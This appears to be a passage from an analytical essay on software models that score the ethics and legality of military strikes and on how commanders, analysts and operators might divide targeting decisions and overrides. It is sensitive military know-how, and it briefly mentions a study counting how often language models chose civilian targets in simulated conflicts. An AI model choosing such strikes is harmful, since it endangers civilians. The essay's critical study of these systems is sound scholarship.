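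A larger weakness is in target identification, which happens before the governor applies its rules. Arkin's team assumed that sensors would eventually identify targets and estimate their own uncertainty accurately. If the software misidentified the irrigation rig in the valley as a launcher with high confidence, the governor would apply its rules correctly, but as if the rig were a launcher.

### The Relative Ethical Violation model

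A block gives a yes or no for one attack at a time. A commander with two lawful but unattractive options needs to compare them, and a group at the University of Alabama in Huntsville has built two models for this purpose.

The first was the Metric of Evil, which the university developed for the US Army. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* (Reed and Jones, 2013) explains that the user estimates 27 consequences of each option, from civilians killed to national promises broken, and marks each as intended or merely foreseen. The model raises every count to a power below one before weighting it, so each further death adds less than the one before. In one reported set of values, the power was 0.5, which makes 100 deaths only ten times as bad as one. The same set gave civilian deaths 90 per cent of the total weight, so most of the other 26 consequences had little effect on the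 score.

Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, replaced the count of consequences with a list of principles. They drew these from four sources: the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, the four standard principles of medical ethics, a US military guide to the law of armed conflict, and just war theory in its Catholic version. A principle earned one point for appearing in either of the first two sources and two points for appearing in either of the military ones. Four principles scored at least four points out of six:

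- avoiding harm to civilians
- necessity, meaning that the action is militarily necessary and peaceful means have failed
- proportionality, which here means not doing far more damage than the enemy's aggression did
- a reasonable prospect of success

The principle that only a proper authority may order an attack scored three and was left out of the resulting Relative Ethical Violation (REV) model. The model's scores therefore do not depend on whether the person approving a strike has the authority to do so.

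To compare courses of action A and B, the model takes the amount by which each one violates each principle, subtracts A's violation from B's, multiplies the difference by the principle's weight, and adds up the results:

ΔV = w₁(b₁ − a₁) + w₂(b₂ − a₂) + w₃(b₃ − a₃) + w₄(b₄ − a₄)

Here a₁ is A's violation of the first principle, b₁ is B's, and w₁ is the weight of that principle. A positive total means B's violations are worse overall, so the model should recommend A. The paper's printed rule has this backwards, recommending B when the total is positive and A when it is negative.

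In one of the paper's scenarios, for example, an enemy force has seized a border village. A ground assault (A) would retake it but cause about 700 civilian casualties, violating the civilian-harm principle (weight 1.00). An air strike (B) on an enemy base would cause 5,000 casualties, all combatants, violating proportionality (weight 0.25). With each violation counted as 1, the total is 0.25 − 1.00 = −0.75, so the printed rule recommends the ground assault. The error is probably only in the text. If the software had followed the printed rule, the fitted weights would mean that experts preferred hurting civilians, and nothing else in the paper suggests that. Anyone who programs the model from the article should reverse the rule.

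Reed and colleagues derived the weights from a survey with six scenarios, each setting one principle against another and loosely based on real events such as the sinking of the *General Belgrano* in the Falklands War. They contacted more than 1,000 people directly and received 141 sets of answers. By participants' own classification, 51 came from people with military expertise, 35 from people with expertise in the humanities or related work such as counselling, and 55 from non-experts. For each scenario, participants said whether one option was clearly or somewhat ethically preferable to the other, or whether neither was. The team then tried 625 combinations of weights, refined the best one, and settled on 1.00 for civilian harm, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0.00 for prospect of success.

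To measure agreement, the team repeatedly split the 86 experts at random into two halves. They used one half's answers as the standard and marked everyone else's, including the other half's, as agreeing or disagreeing with it. The score is agreements minus disagreements, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to 1. The right-hand column below shows each score as the share of comparisons that matched.

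| Source of the answers | Agreement with experts | Share that matched |
|---|---|---|
| REV model, fitted weights | −0.065 | 47% |
| Metric of Evil, refitted | −0.244 | 38% |
| Military experts | −0.246 | 38% |
| All experts | −0.252 | 37% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37% |
| Humanities experts | −0.260 | 37% |
| Random answers | −0.273 | 36% |
| REV model, civilian harm only | −0.378 | 31% |
| REV model, equal weights | −0.644 | 18% |

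Every score is negative, which means there was more disagreement than agreement. Experts matched other experts 37 per cent of the time, and random answers matched experts 36 per cent of the time. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that this is partly because they chose hard dilemmas, but such low agreement is still remarkable for a group whose judgement was supposed to set the standard.

The fitted model did better than any group of people, and Reed and colleagues concluded that a quantitative model can replicate experts' ethical trade-offs. It can do so in a limited sense, because a model that gives the most popular answer to each question will match a divided group more often than a typical member does. The team also tested the model on the same six scenarios they had used to choose its weights, so the result does not show how it would perform on a new scenario.

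The weights are less precise than they look. Each scenario set a violation of one principle against a violation of another. If the model recorded a violation simply as present or absent, as the description of the scenarios suggests, its answer depended only on which of the two weights was larger. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would have produced the same six answers as the published ones. The survey therefore supports a ranking, with civilian harm first and prospect of success last, but gives a commander little evidence of how much more one principle matters than the next. The sizes of these differences become important when an attack violates several principles by different amounts.

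### A launcher beside a clinic

Consider an invented case. A rocket launcher is standing beside a clinic, within range of friendly troops. The commander can strike now, or wait for the launcher to move while a drone takes a closer look. The staff score each option from 0 to 1 on three kinds of violation, and all the numbers are made up for the purpose:

| | Civilian harm | Risk to own troops | Lack of verification |
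|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

One officer weights these at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Striking now scores 0.30 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.43, and waiting scores 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.30. The lower total is better, so waiting is the recommended option.

A second officer, whose troops are under the rockets, gives weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Striking now then scores 0.18 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.29, and waiting scores 0.06 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.43. The model recommends striking, which has the lower score. The officers accept the same facts, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

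A new estimate of harm can also change the recommendation, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose an analyst learns that most of the patients have left and lowers the civilian harm of an immediate strike from 0.6 to 0.3. With the first officer's weights, the score for striking now falls to 0.28, just under the 0.30 for waiting, so the model recommends striking now. If the staff haven't agreed how many patients or how much damage to the clinic 0.6 represents, another analyst might have entered 0.3 from the start.

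An ethical governor would instead block the attack if every available release point would damage the clinic, however much weight anyone gave to the troops under the rockets. In a weighted sum, enough danger to one's own side can outweigh any harm to civilians. But the governor never scores the harm that follows from holding fire. A force could use prohibitions to remove the unlawful options and a weighted sum to rank the rest, which seems better than relying on either alone.

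### TEELAWS and the arithmetic of doubt

The 0.5 for lack of verification was an assumption. A Bayesian model calculates this kind of doubt by revising a probability when new evidence comes in. West Point, the US Army's officer academy, has been testing one in training software called TEELAWS (Training Ethical Employment of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems).

In April, Bartelt (2026) reported in *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the academy had developed the software with the company Perceptronics Solutions and was trying it out in a philosophy course. Cadets play tactical decision games in which they choose a course of action and divide its tasks between people and autonomous weapons. The ethical decision model gives each course of action an ethical score, which is its level of confidence that the action complies with the law of armed conflict. It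 also identifies the factors that most influence the score, which the software uses in its coaching.

The underlying rule is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a vehicle is a launcher. A sensor that detects 90 per cent of launchers, but also wrongly flags 20 per cent of other vehicles, then reports that this one is a launcher.

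Among 100 such vehicles, 50 would be launchers, and the sensor would flag 45 of them. It would also flag 10 of the other 50. Of the 55 flagged vehicles, 45 would be launchers, so a flag raises the probability that a vehicle is a launcher from 50 to 82 per cent.

The starting probability matters as much as the sensor's accuracy. In a district where only one suspicious vehicle in ten is a launcher, the same report raises the probability to just 33 per cent. A second report from an equally good sensor would raise the original 82 per cent to 95, but only if the two sensors err independently. Two programs that rely on the same outdated map are likely to make the same mistakes, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

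Changing one number at a time shows which factor affects the result most. If the sensor caught every launcher instead of 90 per cent of them, the 82 per cent probability would rise only to 83. If the sensor's false alarm rate fell from 20 to 5 per cent, the probability would rise to 95. So the analyst should look for evidence that distinguishes a launcher from a farm vehicle, and needn't worry much about the launchers that the sensor misses. This is probably the most useful thing a staff can get from a Bayesian model, because they learn where to look next as well as how unsure to be.

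Being confident that a vehicle is a launcher, however, is not enough to be confident that an attack is lawful. A model of legality must also include the civilians nearby, the expected harm and the military advantage, and some of these require judgement as well as facts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study that tests language models in simulated conflicts, counts how often a model chooses to strike purely civilian targets and treats any such choice as a sign of a clear breach. It separately counts strikes on dual-use infrastructure, which serves both civilians and the military, because these strikes may be lawful and require a judgement of proportionality.

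No sensor can detect whether harm is "excessive", so a person has to set the limit in advance. *Supporting Ethical Decision-Making for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2024 article that Perceptronics lists among its publications, describes a Bayesian model that works this way. According to the abstract, people set the ethical preferences and thresholds, and the model then produces a strike or no-strike score and suggests ways to reduce the uncertainty. A score of 82 per cent could therefore reflect doubt about the target vehicle, a strict limit on civilian harm, or both. A commander who sees only the score can't tell whether to send another drone or consult a lawyer.

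It is also unclear whether any probability is enough to justify killing. If a force attacked every vehicle that reached 82 per cent in the example, 10 out of every 55 would not be launchers. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, suggests that an autonomous system could act on degrees of belief when the stakes are low, such as when navigating, but should meet a higher standard before targeting with lethal intent. That standard includes examining how the system reached its belief and getting appropriate human input. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves open how much checking turns a strong belief into knowledge.

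There is still no evidence that TEELAWS improves decisions. Bartelt, who works in West Point's public affairs office, reported praise from an instructor and from the cadets who helped to develop the software, but no comparison with cadets who didn't use it. A doubtful score at least does less harm in a classroom, where cadets can argue about it without anyone having fired a weapon.

### Testing the weapon before the attack

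The models so far score a particular attack. A commander also needs to know whether the weapon can be trusted in the kind of place where it will be sent. *REBAR*, short for Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, describes a way to test this (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work.

The method starts from the principles that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The team broke these five principles down into 135 things that a computer can measure in a simulation, such as whether a drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that contain it. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100. For spotting vehicles, an example table rates the difficulty of the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and the test gets the rating of its easiest factor. A drone that succeeds at high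 altitude in very light rain therefore gets credit only for the difficulty of the light rain. This rule keeps developers from claiming too much because one condition was hard.

A weapon receives a score, which is the lowest difficulty at which it passed a test, and a confidence figure, which is the share of tests it passed. In an example from the paper, a drone passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. On a second run it fails only the easiest test, so its score rises to 50 while its confidence drops to about 67 per cent. Diller and colleagues chose this method to track successes and failures separately. It works as long as people report both figures, but in briefings they tend to quote only the score.

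Diller and colleagues tried the method on a simulated quadcopter that searched for military equipment such as a mobile radar. They generated 215 configurations that varied the approach direction, the degree of concealment, and the number and positions of civilians. The drone did well at recognising civilians, enemy forces and other objects, and usually accomplished its mission. But it had low confidence on one measure, refraining from marking a target when bystanders were near, even in the easy configurations. It could recognise a civilian and still mark a target nearby. They concluded that the drone should not go anywhere civilian bystanders are likely.

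That conclusion is more useful to a commander than most ethical scores because the commander can use it directly to limit where the weapon may search. Such a limit would keep this kind of drone away from the farmhouse in the valley. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from one simple search program in one simulated setting, and the team notes that simulation can't measure things like the reliability of a kill switch. "Ethical difficulty" is also a loose term for rain and fog, since they make it harder to see, whereas a launcher beside a clinic is a hard case even in clear weather.

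Arkin has moved in a similar direction. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, another DARPA-funded project, he, Wagner and colleagues propose a rating with a number for legal compliance and optional letters for ethical abilities beyond it. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. The letter A would mark a system that deliberately reduces civilian harm more than the law requires. Because the letters are separate from the number, ethical abilities can't offset an illegal use.

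### Does the number hide the choice?

No published account shows a force using any of these models to decide a real attack, so the arguments for and against them rest on how they work. The governor and the drone that REBAR tested have both run in simulation. The REV model has been tested on survey scenarios, and TEELAWS has been used in a classroom. Perceptronics' article describes wargames as an immediate use for its Bayesian model and mentions actual operations only as a later possibility. When Hyman, a technology writer, asked whether the Pentagon would use the governor, Arkin replied, "You have to ask them." Arkin wrote in 2017 that the battlefield use of ethical software was likely "a decade or two away".

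The main objection is that a score makes a contested moral choice look like a measurement. A commander who sees 0.43 against 0.30 for the launcher beside the clinic may not realise that the result depends on how much weight someone chose to give soldiers' lives against patients' lives. The REV survey strengthens this objection, because if experts agree with one another hardly more often than with random answers, they have no settled view for the weights to represent. Fitting the weights to a survey then only makes one side of a disagreement look official. The choice of scenarios matters too. When Reed and colleagues refitted the Metric of Evil to their new survey, civilian casualties received 51 per cent of the weight and damage to the attacker's own utilities around 40 per cent. Experts also differ between countries, and the trade magazine In Compliance has described a mathematical model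 intended to cope with conflicting national standards.

Defenders can answer that an officer who decides by instinct also trades patients against soldiers, but nobody can see how much weight the officer gives each. Reed and Jones say one purpose of the Metric of Evil is to make "implicit and unconscious priorities" explicit. The launcher case gives the defenders some support. On those scores, striking now is worse than waiting by 0.4 on civilian harm and by 0.4 on verification, but better by 0.5 on risk to the troops. The model therefore recommends waiting whenever the weight on the troops is below about 0.44, however the rest is divided between the other two. The officers disagree only about whether that weight should be above or below 0.44, which they might not have discovered by arguing without the model.

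This reply is persuasive only if the people concerned can see the weights and try others. Designers have a reason to prevent this, because someone could manipulate the weights to justify a questionable course of action, as Reed and colleagues warn. The Metric of Evil did not let its users change them. But a commander who can't try different weights can't discover whether the recommendation depends on them. It would be better to let people experiment freely and to keep a record of the initial and final weights. Without such a record, commanders could easily use the model to excuse bad decisions. Reed and Jones suggest that their tool could validate that a commander's decision "took morality into account", but a low score would do that equally well for a careful commander and for one who had adjusted the inputs until they produced the desired score.

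Some choices would stay hidden even then, because people make them before setting the weights. Reed and colleagues decided to count military sources double when they selected the principles. The staff decide which options to enter, and a model can rank two options well even if both are bad. One survey participant complained that they could often think of much better options than the two offered.

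Elke Schwarz rejects the whole approach. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026) argues that people should ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what would make weapons legally compliant. An ethical decision model cannot answer that question because it compares the options for one attack and does not account for how many attacks there will be. If a force used such a model to halve the civilian harm from each strike, and then felt able to strike three times as often, total civilian harm would rise by 50 percent even though every score had improved.

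## What should the commander, the analysts and the operator each decide?

A model's recommendation depends on its weights, its facts and its list of options, and a different person usually supplies each. How much each person should decide depends partly on how much that person can change the recommendation. The launcher beside the clinic is a convenient example for working this out because the numbers are small.

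### How each role can change the answer

The model recommends the option with the lower score. With the first officer's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it initially recommended waiting. The intelligence analyst then lowered the estimated civilian harm of a strike from 0.6 to 0.3, and the recommendation changed to striking now, which scored 0.28 against 0.30 for waiting. The commander had not changed the weights and might not know that the estimate had changed.

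The operations analyst can change which option scores best by adding another one, without disputing any fact. Suppose the analyst adds a third option, a smaller weapon, and scores it at 0.2 for civilian harm, 0.2 for risk to the troops and 0.3 for lack of verification. Its total is 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.22, which is lower, and therefore better, than the totals for the other two.

Both officers now prefer the smaller weapon. With the second officer's weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, it scores 0.21, against 0.29 for the original strike and 0.43 for waiting. The officers seemed to disagree about how to value patients' lives against soldiers' lives, and may still, but they no longer have to resolve that before acting. A commander who receives only two options should probably ask what other options the staff left out before adjusting any weights.

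The operator enters no numbers but is the last person to see the clinic. Suppose an ambulance unloads more patients there just before the launch. With the first officer's weights, the smaller weapon ranks above waiting only if its civilian harm is below 0.36. Nobody can recognise 0.36 on a video feed, so the operations analyst has to turn it into an instruction, such as calling off the attack if more than two people are standing outside the clinic. The commander can then approve that instruction along with the attack.

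A duplicated report is harder to notice than any of these changes. In the earlier sensor example, a second, independent report raised the probability of a launcher from 82 to 95 per cent. Suppose instead the first report reaches the model twice, once from the sensor feed and once in a summary that another unit wrote from the same feed. The model will again show 95 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new. If the force requires 90 per cent before an attack, the duplicate would be enough to meet that threshold.

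In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) also states explicitly that Bayesian methods can help against a deceptive enemy only if the sources are independent. A clever enemy could also plant false information in several types of data at once. The operations analyst sees two entries with different labels and has no particular reason to doubt them. The intelligence analyst could trace both to one camera, but may never see how the model counted them.

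Each input therefore needs someone other than its author who can see it and question it:

- *The weights.* Both analysts and the legal adviser should see them, because they can tell the commander when one weight is so large that the evidence hardly matters.
- *The evidence.* The operations analyst, the legal adviser and the commander should see each estimate with its source and its age. The intelligence analyst should also see how the model used it.
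- *The options.* The commander should see which ones the staff rejected, and the operator should be able to say that a weapon can't do what the plan assumes.
- *The limits on the weapon.* The operator needs these, together with the facts behind them, more than the score. An operator who knows that the plan assumes an empty clinic will understand what an ambulance means.

Letting people see an input is of little use if challenging it has no effect. A challenge should hold up the recommendation until someone answers it or the commander records a reason for going ahead anyway. The software should also show everyone when an input has changed since the commander last looked at it.

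### Who should own each task

The assignments below are a proposal and do not describe any force's current practice. Each task goes to the person who knows most about it, unless that person has a strong reason to want a particular answer.

| Task | Owner | Reason | Main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting values and limits | Commander, within bounds from higher headquarters | Has to justify the trade between patients and soldiers | Higher headquarters alone, because it is not under fire |
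| Supplying evidence | Intelligence analyst | Knows where each report came from | An AI agent, because it can read every feed |
| Preparing options | Operations analyst | Knows the weapons and their effects | An AI agent, because it can draft options in seconds |
| Running the model | Operations analyst | Owns neither the weights nor the evidence | Commander, who would learn how the weights affect the result |
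| Approving the attack | Commander | Has the authority and knows what the target is worth | Operator, who has the latest picture |
| Activating the weapon | Operator | Can compare the scene with the approved limits | Software that launches on approval, because it saves time |
| Overriding a recommendation to attack | Operator, or the commander | The operator often sees the change first | Commander alone, who knows what a delay would cost |
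| Overriding a block | Commander, with a second person's agreement | The operator sees only part of the evidence | Operator, who may be the only person available |
| Recording | Operations analyst, using automatic logs | People tend to leave out their own mistakes | Each role, in its own written report |
| Reviewing | Investigators from outside the unit | Have no comrades to protect | Commander, who knows the circumstances best |

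The weights are the hardest decision to assign. The second officer, whose troops were under the rockets, doubled the weight on their safety. A distant headquarters would be calmer but would know less about the danger. Letting headquarters set a range and the commander choose within it seems a sensible compromise, but the range alone can settle the decision. In the original choice between two options, the model recommended waiting whenever the weight on the troops was below about 0.44. A cap of 0.4 would have ruled out the strike in advance, whatever weight the commander chose within the range. Headquarters should test its range on cases like this one before issuing it.

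There is also a good argument for letting the commander run the model, because changing the weights is the quickest way to find out whether they affect the result. But the commander might keep changing them until the strike comes out as the best option. One solution is to give the commander a copy to experiment with while the operations analyst runs the version that goes on record.

In a small unit, one officer may do the work of both analysts, so nobody independent checks the evidence before it enters the model. When there is time, an analyst at the next headquarters could at least check the sources by radio. When there isn't, the record should show that one person did both jobs.

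TEELAWS, the training software at West Point, gives cadets some practice in dividing up the work. Its task tables break a course of action into subtasks and assign each one to the weapon, the commander or another human. Listing the commander separately shows which subtasks need authority as well as attention. But the single category for other humans covers both the analyst who traces a report to its source and the operator who sees the ambulance arrive, and they catch different mistakes.

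### Who may overrule the software?

Arkin's ethical governor can block an attack, so its designers had to decide who could overrule it. A companion program, the responsibility advisor, handles part of the override process. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe a prototype that deals with responsibility before the mission starts, and they consider what follows if operators can override the system. The design includes an override screen on which the operator accepts responsibility for the decision. The program also warns the operator when an attack may break a rule (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*).

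There are two overrides. The negative one stops the robot from shooting, and Arkin told Hyman it is "like a big red button". The positive one is for when the robot will not engage but the operator insists that it can.

The power to stop an attack and the power to force one should not belong to the same people. If an operator wrongly stops an attack on the launcher, the launcher may do serious harm by firing on friendly troops, but the staff may still get another chance to strike it. Wrongly forcing the attack kills the patients, which no later decision can undo. This difference is a reason to let the operator stop an attack alone and to make forcing one much harder.

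The operator has some claim to the positive override. The governor may be using an old map that shows a clinic where the operator can see an empty building. But the operator usually sees one video feed, often under pressure, and may not know why the staff marked the building as protected. It would be better for the operator to report the mistake and for the intelligence analyst to confirm it. The staff could then correct the map and run the check again, which is safer than attacking while the building is still marked as a clinic in the software.

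Other blocks come from rules or law rather than factual mistakes. If the rules of engagement forbid the attack, only an authority that can change those rules should be able to lift the block. If the law of armed conflict forbids it, no commander has the power to permit it, even by accepting responsibility on a screen. The governor already requires "two-key" permission to change a stored legal prohibition. Overriding one has the same effect for a single attack, so it should require at least as much agreement.

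Sometimes there will be no time to involve a second person. The commander could decide before the mission which blocks one person may lift in an emergency. These might include a block caused by a missing data field, but should not include one caused by a protected building.

### How much can the commander decide in advance?

Once a loitering munition is out of radio contact, nobody can override it, so any human judgement about its target has to come earlier. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, call this prior control and contrast it with real-time control, in which a person acts as the problem arises. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) explain in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that before the mission there is time to think, but the information is less accurate. During the mission the information is better, if it reaches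 the person at all, but there may be no time to use it. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

On this view, control is spread over people as well as time. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an account that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war, and conclude that there is no single moral decision-maker. Merel Ekelhof, who studied military targeting for her 2019 doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War*, made a similar argument. By the time a pilot releases a bomb on a planned target, other people have chosen the target, identified it and estimated the harm, so most of the human control is exercised outside the cockpit.

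This describes targeting more accurately than the loop terms do, but spreading control over ten people helps only if each of them knows which part is theirs. Otherwise, an intelligence analyst may assume that the commander will weigh the risk to the clinic, while the commander assumes that a building in an approved file must be clear, and nobody decides whether to accept that risk.

It can also be hard to tell whether a machine is carrying out a human decision or making its own. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three examples. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before launch. A naval mine that waits for the sound of a certain ship has a less precise instruction. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has to interpret what a threat is. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that there is no clear boundary and leave experts to judge where it lies.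 The lesson for staff is to describe the target by features that a sensor can detect, and to avoid words like "threat" that leave the judgement to the software.

#### Deveraux's checklist

In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) places most of the human judgement before the weapon is activated. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgement, and Deveraux proposes that lawful planning by staff trained and certified on the weapon should meet that standard. The staff would work through a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, how long the weapon may go without human contact, and which targets it may attack in each phase of an operation.

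How senior the commander must be would depend on the weapon. A joint task force or division might control the most contentious ones, which fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could approve the use of others. Deveraux argues that keeping all approvals at the top would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that hardly anyone could use.

The roles differ between the monograph's scenarios. In a coordinated attack on command posts and long-range artillery, the certified people are the planners at headquarters. In another scenario, a swarm of small drones protects a ground unit from enemy aircraft. A certified operator supervises the swarm on a tablet, but the commander can free the operator from that duty if the enemy is about to overrun the unit. This is understandable, since the operator may need to pick up a rifle, but it removes supervision when the situation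 is changing fastest. These drones attack other drones and aircraft, so the risk to civilians is smaller than it would be over a town.

A third scenario is more worrying. Loitering munitions watch a supply route that Deveraux assumes enemy forces must use, and they may attack when they detect a bulk fuel carrier or three or more vehicles together. An aid convoy would also meet the condition for vehicles travelling together, as would three families leaving a village in separate cars. Civilians' safety then depends almost entirely on the intelligence analyst's judgement that they do not use the road, which could become wrong within hours.

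Deveraux also wants to redefine "the loop" to include every human decision about a weapon's design and use, so that no weapon could be outside human control. This corrects the habit of looking only at the moment of firing, but it makes human control true by definition, even in a badly planned attack. The checklist is the more useful part of the proposal because a staff can fail to complete it.

#### Devitt's advance control directives

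Devitt bases the advance control directive on medicine's advance care directive, in which a patient sets out which treatments to give or withhold if the patient later becomes unable to decide. An advance control directive would similarly set out decisions in advance for a weapon that acts too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that they stop paying attention.

The commander would prepare and sign the directive with help from lawyers, technical experts, operational experts and people who run simulations. They would first rehearse the mission at a speed that humans can follow, slowing down a cyber weapon's decisions or speeding up a long undersea patrol. The directive would describe the weapon and the conditions it needs, the missions and limits the commander authorises, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the legal framework. It would also cover safety procedures, what to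 do with a damaged machine, who is responsible for which functions, and what the weapon must record.

The commander who signs the directive would need to know the weapon in detail. More senior commanders would need a summary of its main decision points, and Devitt suggests that they should accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it. The directive would also cover inaction. For example, if an autonomous vessel comes across civilians on a stranded boat, the commander should already have considered whether it should reveal its position to help them.

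A directive preserves more of the reasoning than Deveraux's checklist does. For example, it can include both the limit, "do not attack within 300 metres of the clinic", and the commander's expectation that patients will return at dusk. An operator who knows about that expectation can see when the plan has stopped making sense.

The medical comparison has an obvious weakness because patients sign for themselves, whereas the people in the clinic have agreed to nothing. But Devitt uses it mainly to explain how a decision can still count as someone's own when it takes effect later, and it works fairly well for that purpose. In medicine, a directive carries less weight if the patient discussed it only once, and a commander who signs after a ten-minute briefing would have a similarly weak claim to have made the decision.

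Time is a bigger problem, because no staff can write a full directive for a launcher that appeared ten minutes ago. They could write one in advance for a class of missions, such as attacks on launchers near protected buildings. On the day of the attack, the commander would still have to decide whether the directive covers this launcher. Devitt offers the idea as a method for states to develop and notes that Australia, the chapter's case study, has not committed to it.

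Both proposals need an expiry time that depends on the evidence. If the intelligence analyst thinks the farmhouse in the valley will stay empty for 20 minutes, a 40-minute search is too long, however carefully the commander approved it.

### Weights that the simulation chooses

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, also move the commander's judgement away from the moment of action, placing it before and after a simulation. People first choose and approve the measures of ethical performance. A computer then runs a great many scenarios and returns a few courses of action, and the commander picks one. Keeping people out of the simulation itself makes sense, because nobody can stop to judge thousands of simulated choices.

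The computer still needs weights to compare those choices. Akay and colleagues calculate them from variance, which is how much an attribute such as casualties differs from one simulated situation to another under each option. They reason that an attribute that hardly varies carries little information. In their example, casualties should count for less if they stay high across all military scenarios.

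This makes some sense when the only question is which option to choose. If every option is expected to kill ten civilians, the death toll doesn't help the commander choose between them. But the commander must also decide whether to attack at all, and those ten expected deaths may be the best reason not to.

The principle can also fail when the task is only to rank the options, because the method calculates its weights from the spread within each option and ignores the gap between their averages. Suppose one option kills 5 civilians in every run and another always kills 50. Neither figure varies, so casualties would get a low weight, even though the choice affects 45 lives. That difference still enters the final score, but the low weight shrinks it.

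The printed formula does not match the principle either. It first works out each option's share of an attribute's total variance:

p(m, r) = variance of attribute r under option m ÷ total variance of attribute r across all options

It then gives each attribute a weight in proportion to its entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. Akay and colleagues write that an attribute should get less weight if its variance is similar for every option, but this formula gives such an attribute the most weight. The formula also leaves out the size of the total variance, so casualties that barely varied could get a high weight or a low one, depending on how that tiny variance was divided. A force that adopted the method would have to choose between the principle and the formula, and neither is a good way to value civilian lives.

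As a safeguard, Akay and colleagues offer a version in which a human expert states in advance what the shares should be, and the program gives more weight to attributes whose simulated shares differ from the expert's. They tested it on an invented case in which an autonomous weapon faces an armoured formation. The program ranks two scenarios by how favourable they are for using the weapon, and here a higher score is better.

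| | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| With the expert's figures | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The expert's figures nearly matched the simulation's for force protection but not for proportionality. The weight on proportionality doubled, and the ranking reversed. Akay and colleagues take this as a sign of how important human judgement is.

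This safeguard is strange because it gives more weight to attributes whose shares the expert predicts badly. If the expert had predicted the shares for proportionality perfectly, that attribute would have received no weight, and force protection alone would have determined the result. An expert who understands civilian harm well could therefore remove it from the calculation.

Akay and colleagues have a partial answer. They assume that the commander has already approved each measure and that its scale reflects how much it matters, and they leave any principle they can't measure for the commander to consider when making the final choice. That choice is the stronger protection, but the commander sees only the few options that survived the weighting, so an option that would spare more civilians may already have been removed. Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous weapon could use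 the method to decide for itself whether to fire, with or without an expert's figures, which would leave no final human choice.

The commander could keep control of the weights without judging every run. The staff could run the simulation with several sets of weights that the commander considers defensible and report which option scores highest under each. The exact weights hardly matter if the same option scores highest every time. If the top option changes, the commander knows which differences between the sets to think about.

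### What Dutch soldiers and officials said

There is little direct evidence on how commanders, analysts and operators would divide these decisions. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, provides some from the Royal Netherlands Army. It draws on three policy documents and eleven interviews with two policymakers, two legal advisers, four operational commanders, two military AI specialists and a Ukrainian drone commander, whose material came from a related study. Several interviewees had more than one role.

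The sample is small, and Schipper chose the participants for their expertise, so the interviews can't show what Dutch soldiers in general think. They are still useful because the participants described procedures they knew.

Some were firm that a person should judge how much civilian harm is acceptable. One said that this depends on the target, the surroundings, the time and the commander's experience, and added, "A device cannot assess that." This supports letting the commander set the weights, but it also casts doubt on whether fixed weights could ever express the commander's judgement.

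A military programmer complained that AI systems find correlations but reason poorly about cause and effect. That applies more to the recognition software on a small drone than to today's largest models. The programmer's stronger point was that testers can only check for what they expect. They can check whether aluminium foil fools a system, but not how it responds to a new kind of tank that nobody has seen. Operators should therefore be free to stop an attack because something looks odd, without having to name the rule it breaks.

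The interviews cover recording and reviewing in the most detail. After every engagement, a Dutch commander writes a report, partly from brief notes made around the time of contact. Only some engagements get a separate damage assessment, which may contradict the report, for example by showing that the dead were civilians. One interviewee said soldiers may feel that reporting truthfully means turning in a comrade. After Dutch aircraft bombed the Iraqi town of Hawija in 2015, the initial report listed collateral damage as "none" when "unknown" would have been accurate.

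The same confusion could do harm before an attack. If nobody has looked for civilians around a building and the software treats the empty field as zero, the building will seem safer to strike than one that analysts have studied. The operations analyst should make the model show "unknown" and leave the option unscored until someone supplies an estimate or the commander accepts a cautious default.

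The Dutch also send the review outside the unit. A military police officer on the mission forwards reports of weapons use to civilian prosecutors, who can open an investigation. This is better than letting the commander who approved an override judge whether it was justified. But the investigators depend on what the unit gives them, so the original inputs and every later change need to be recorded automatically. Deveraux similarly wants mandatory reporting and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation.

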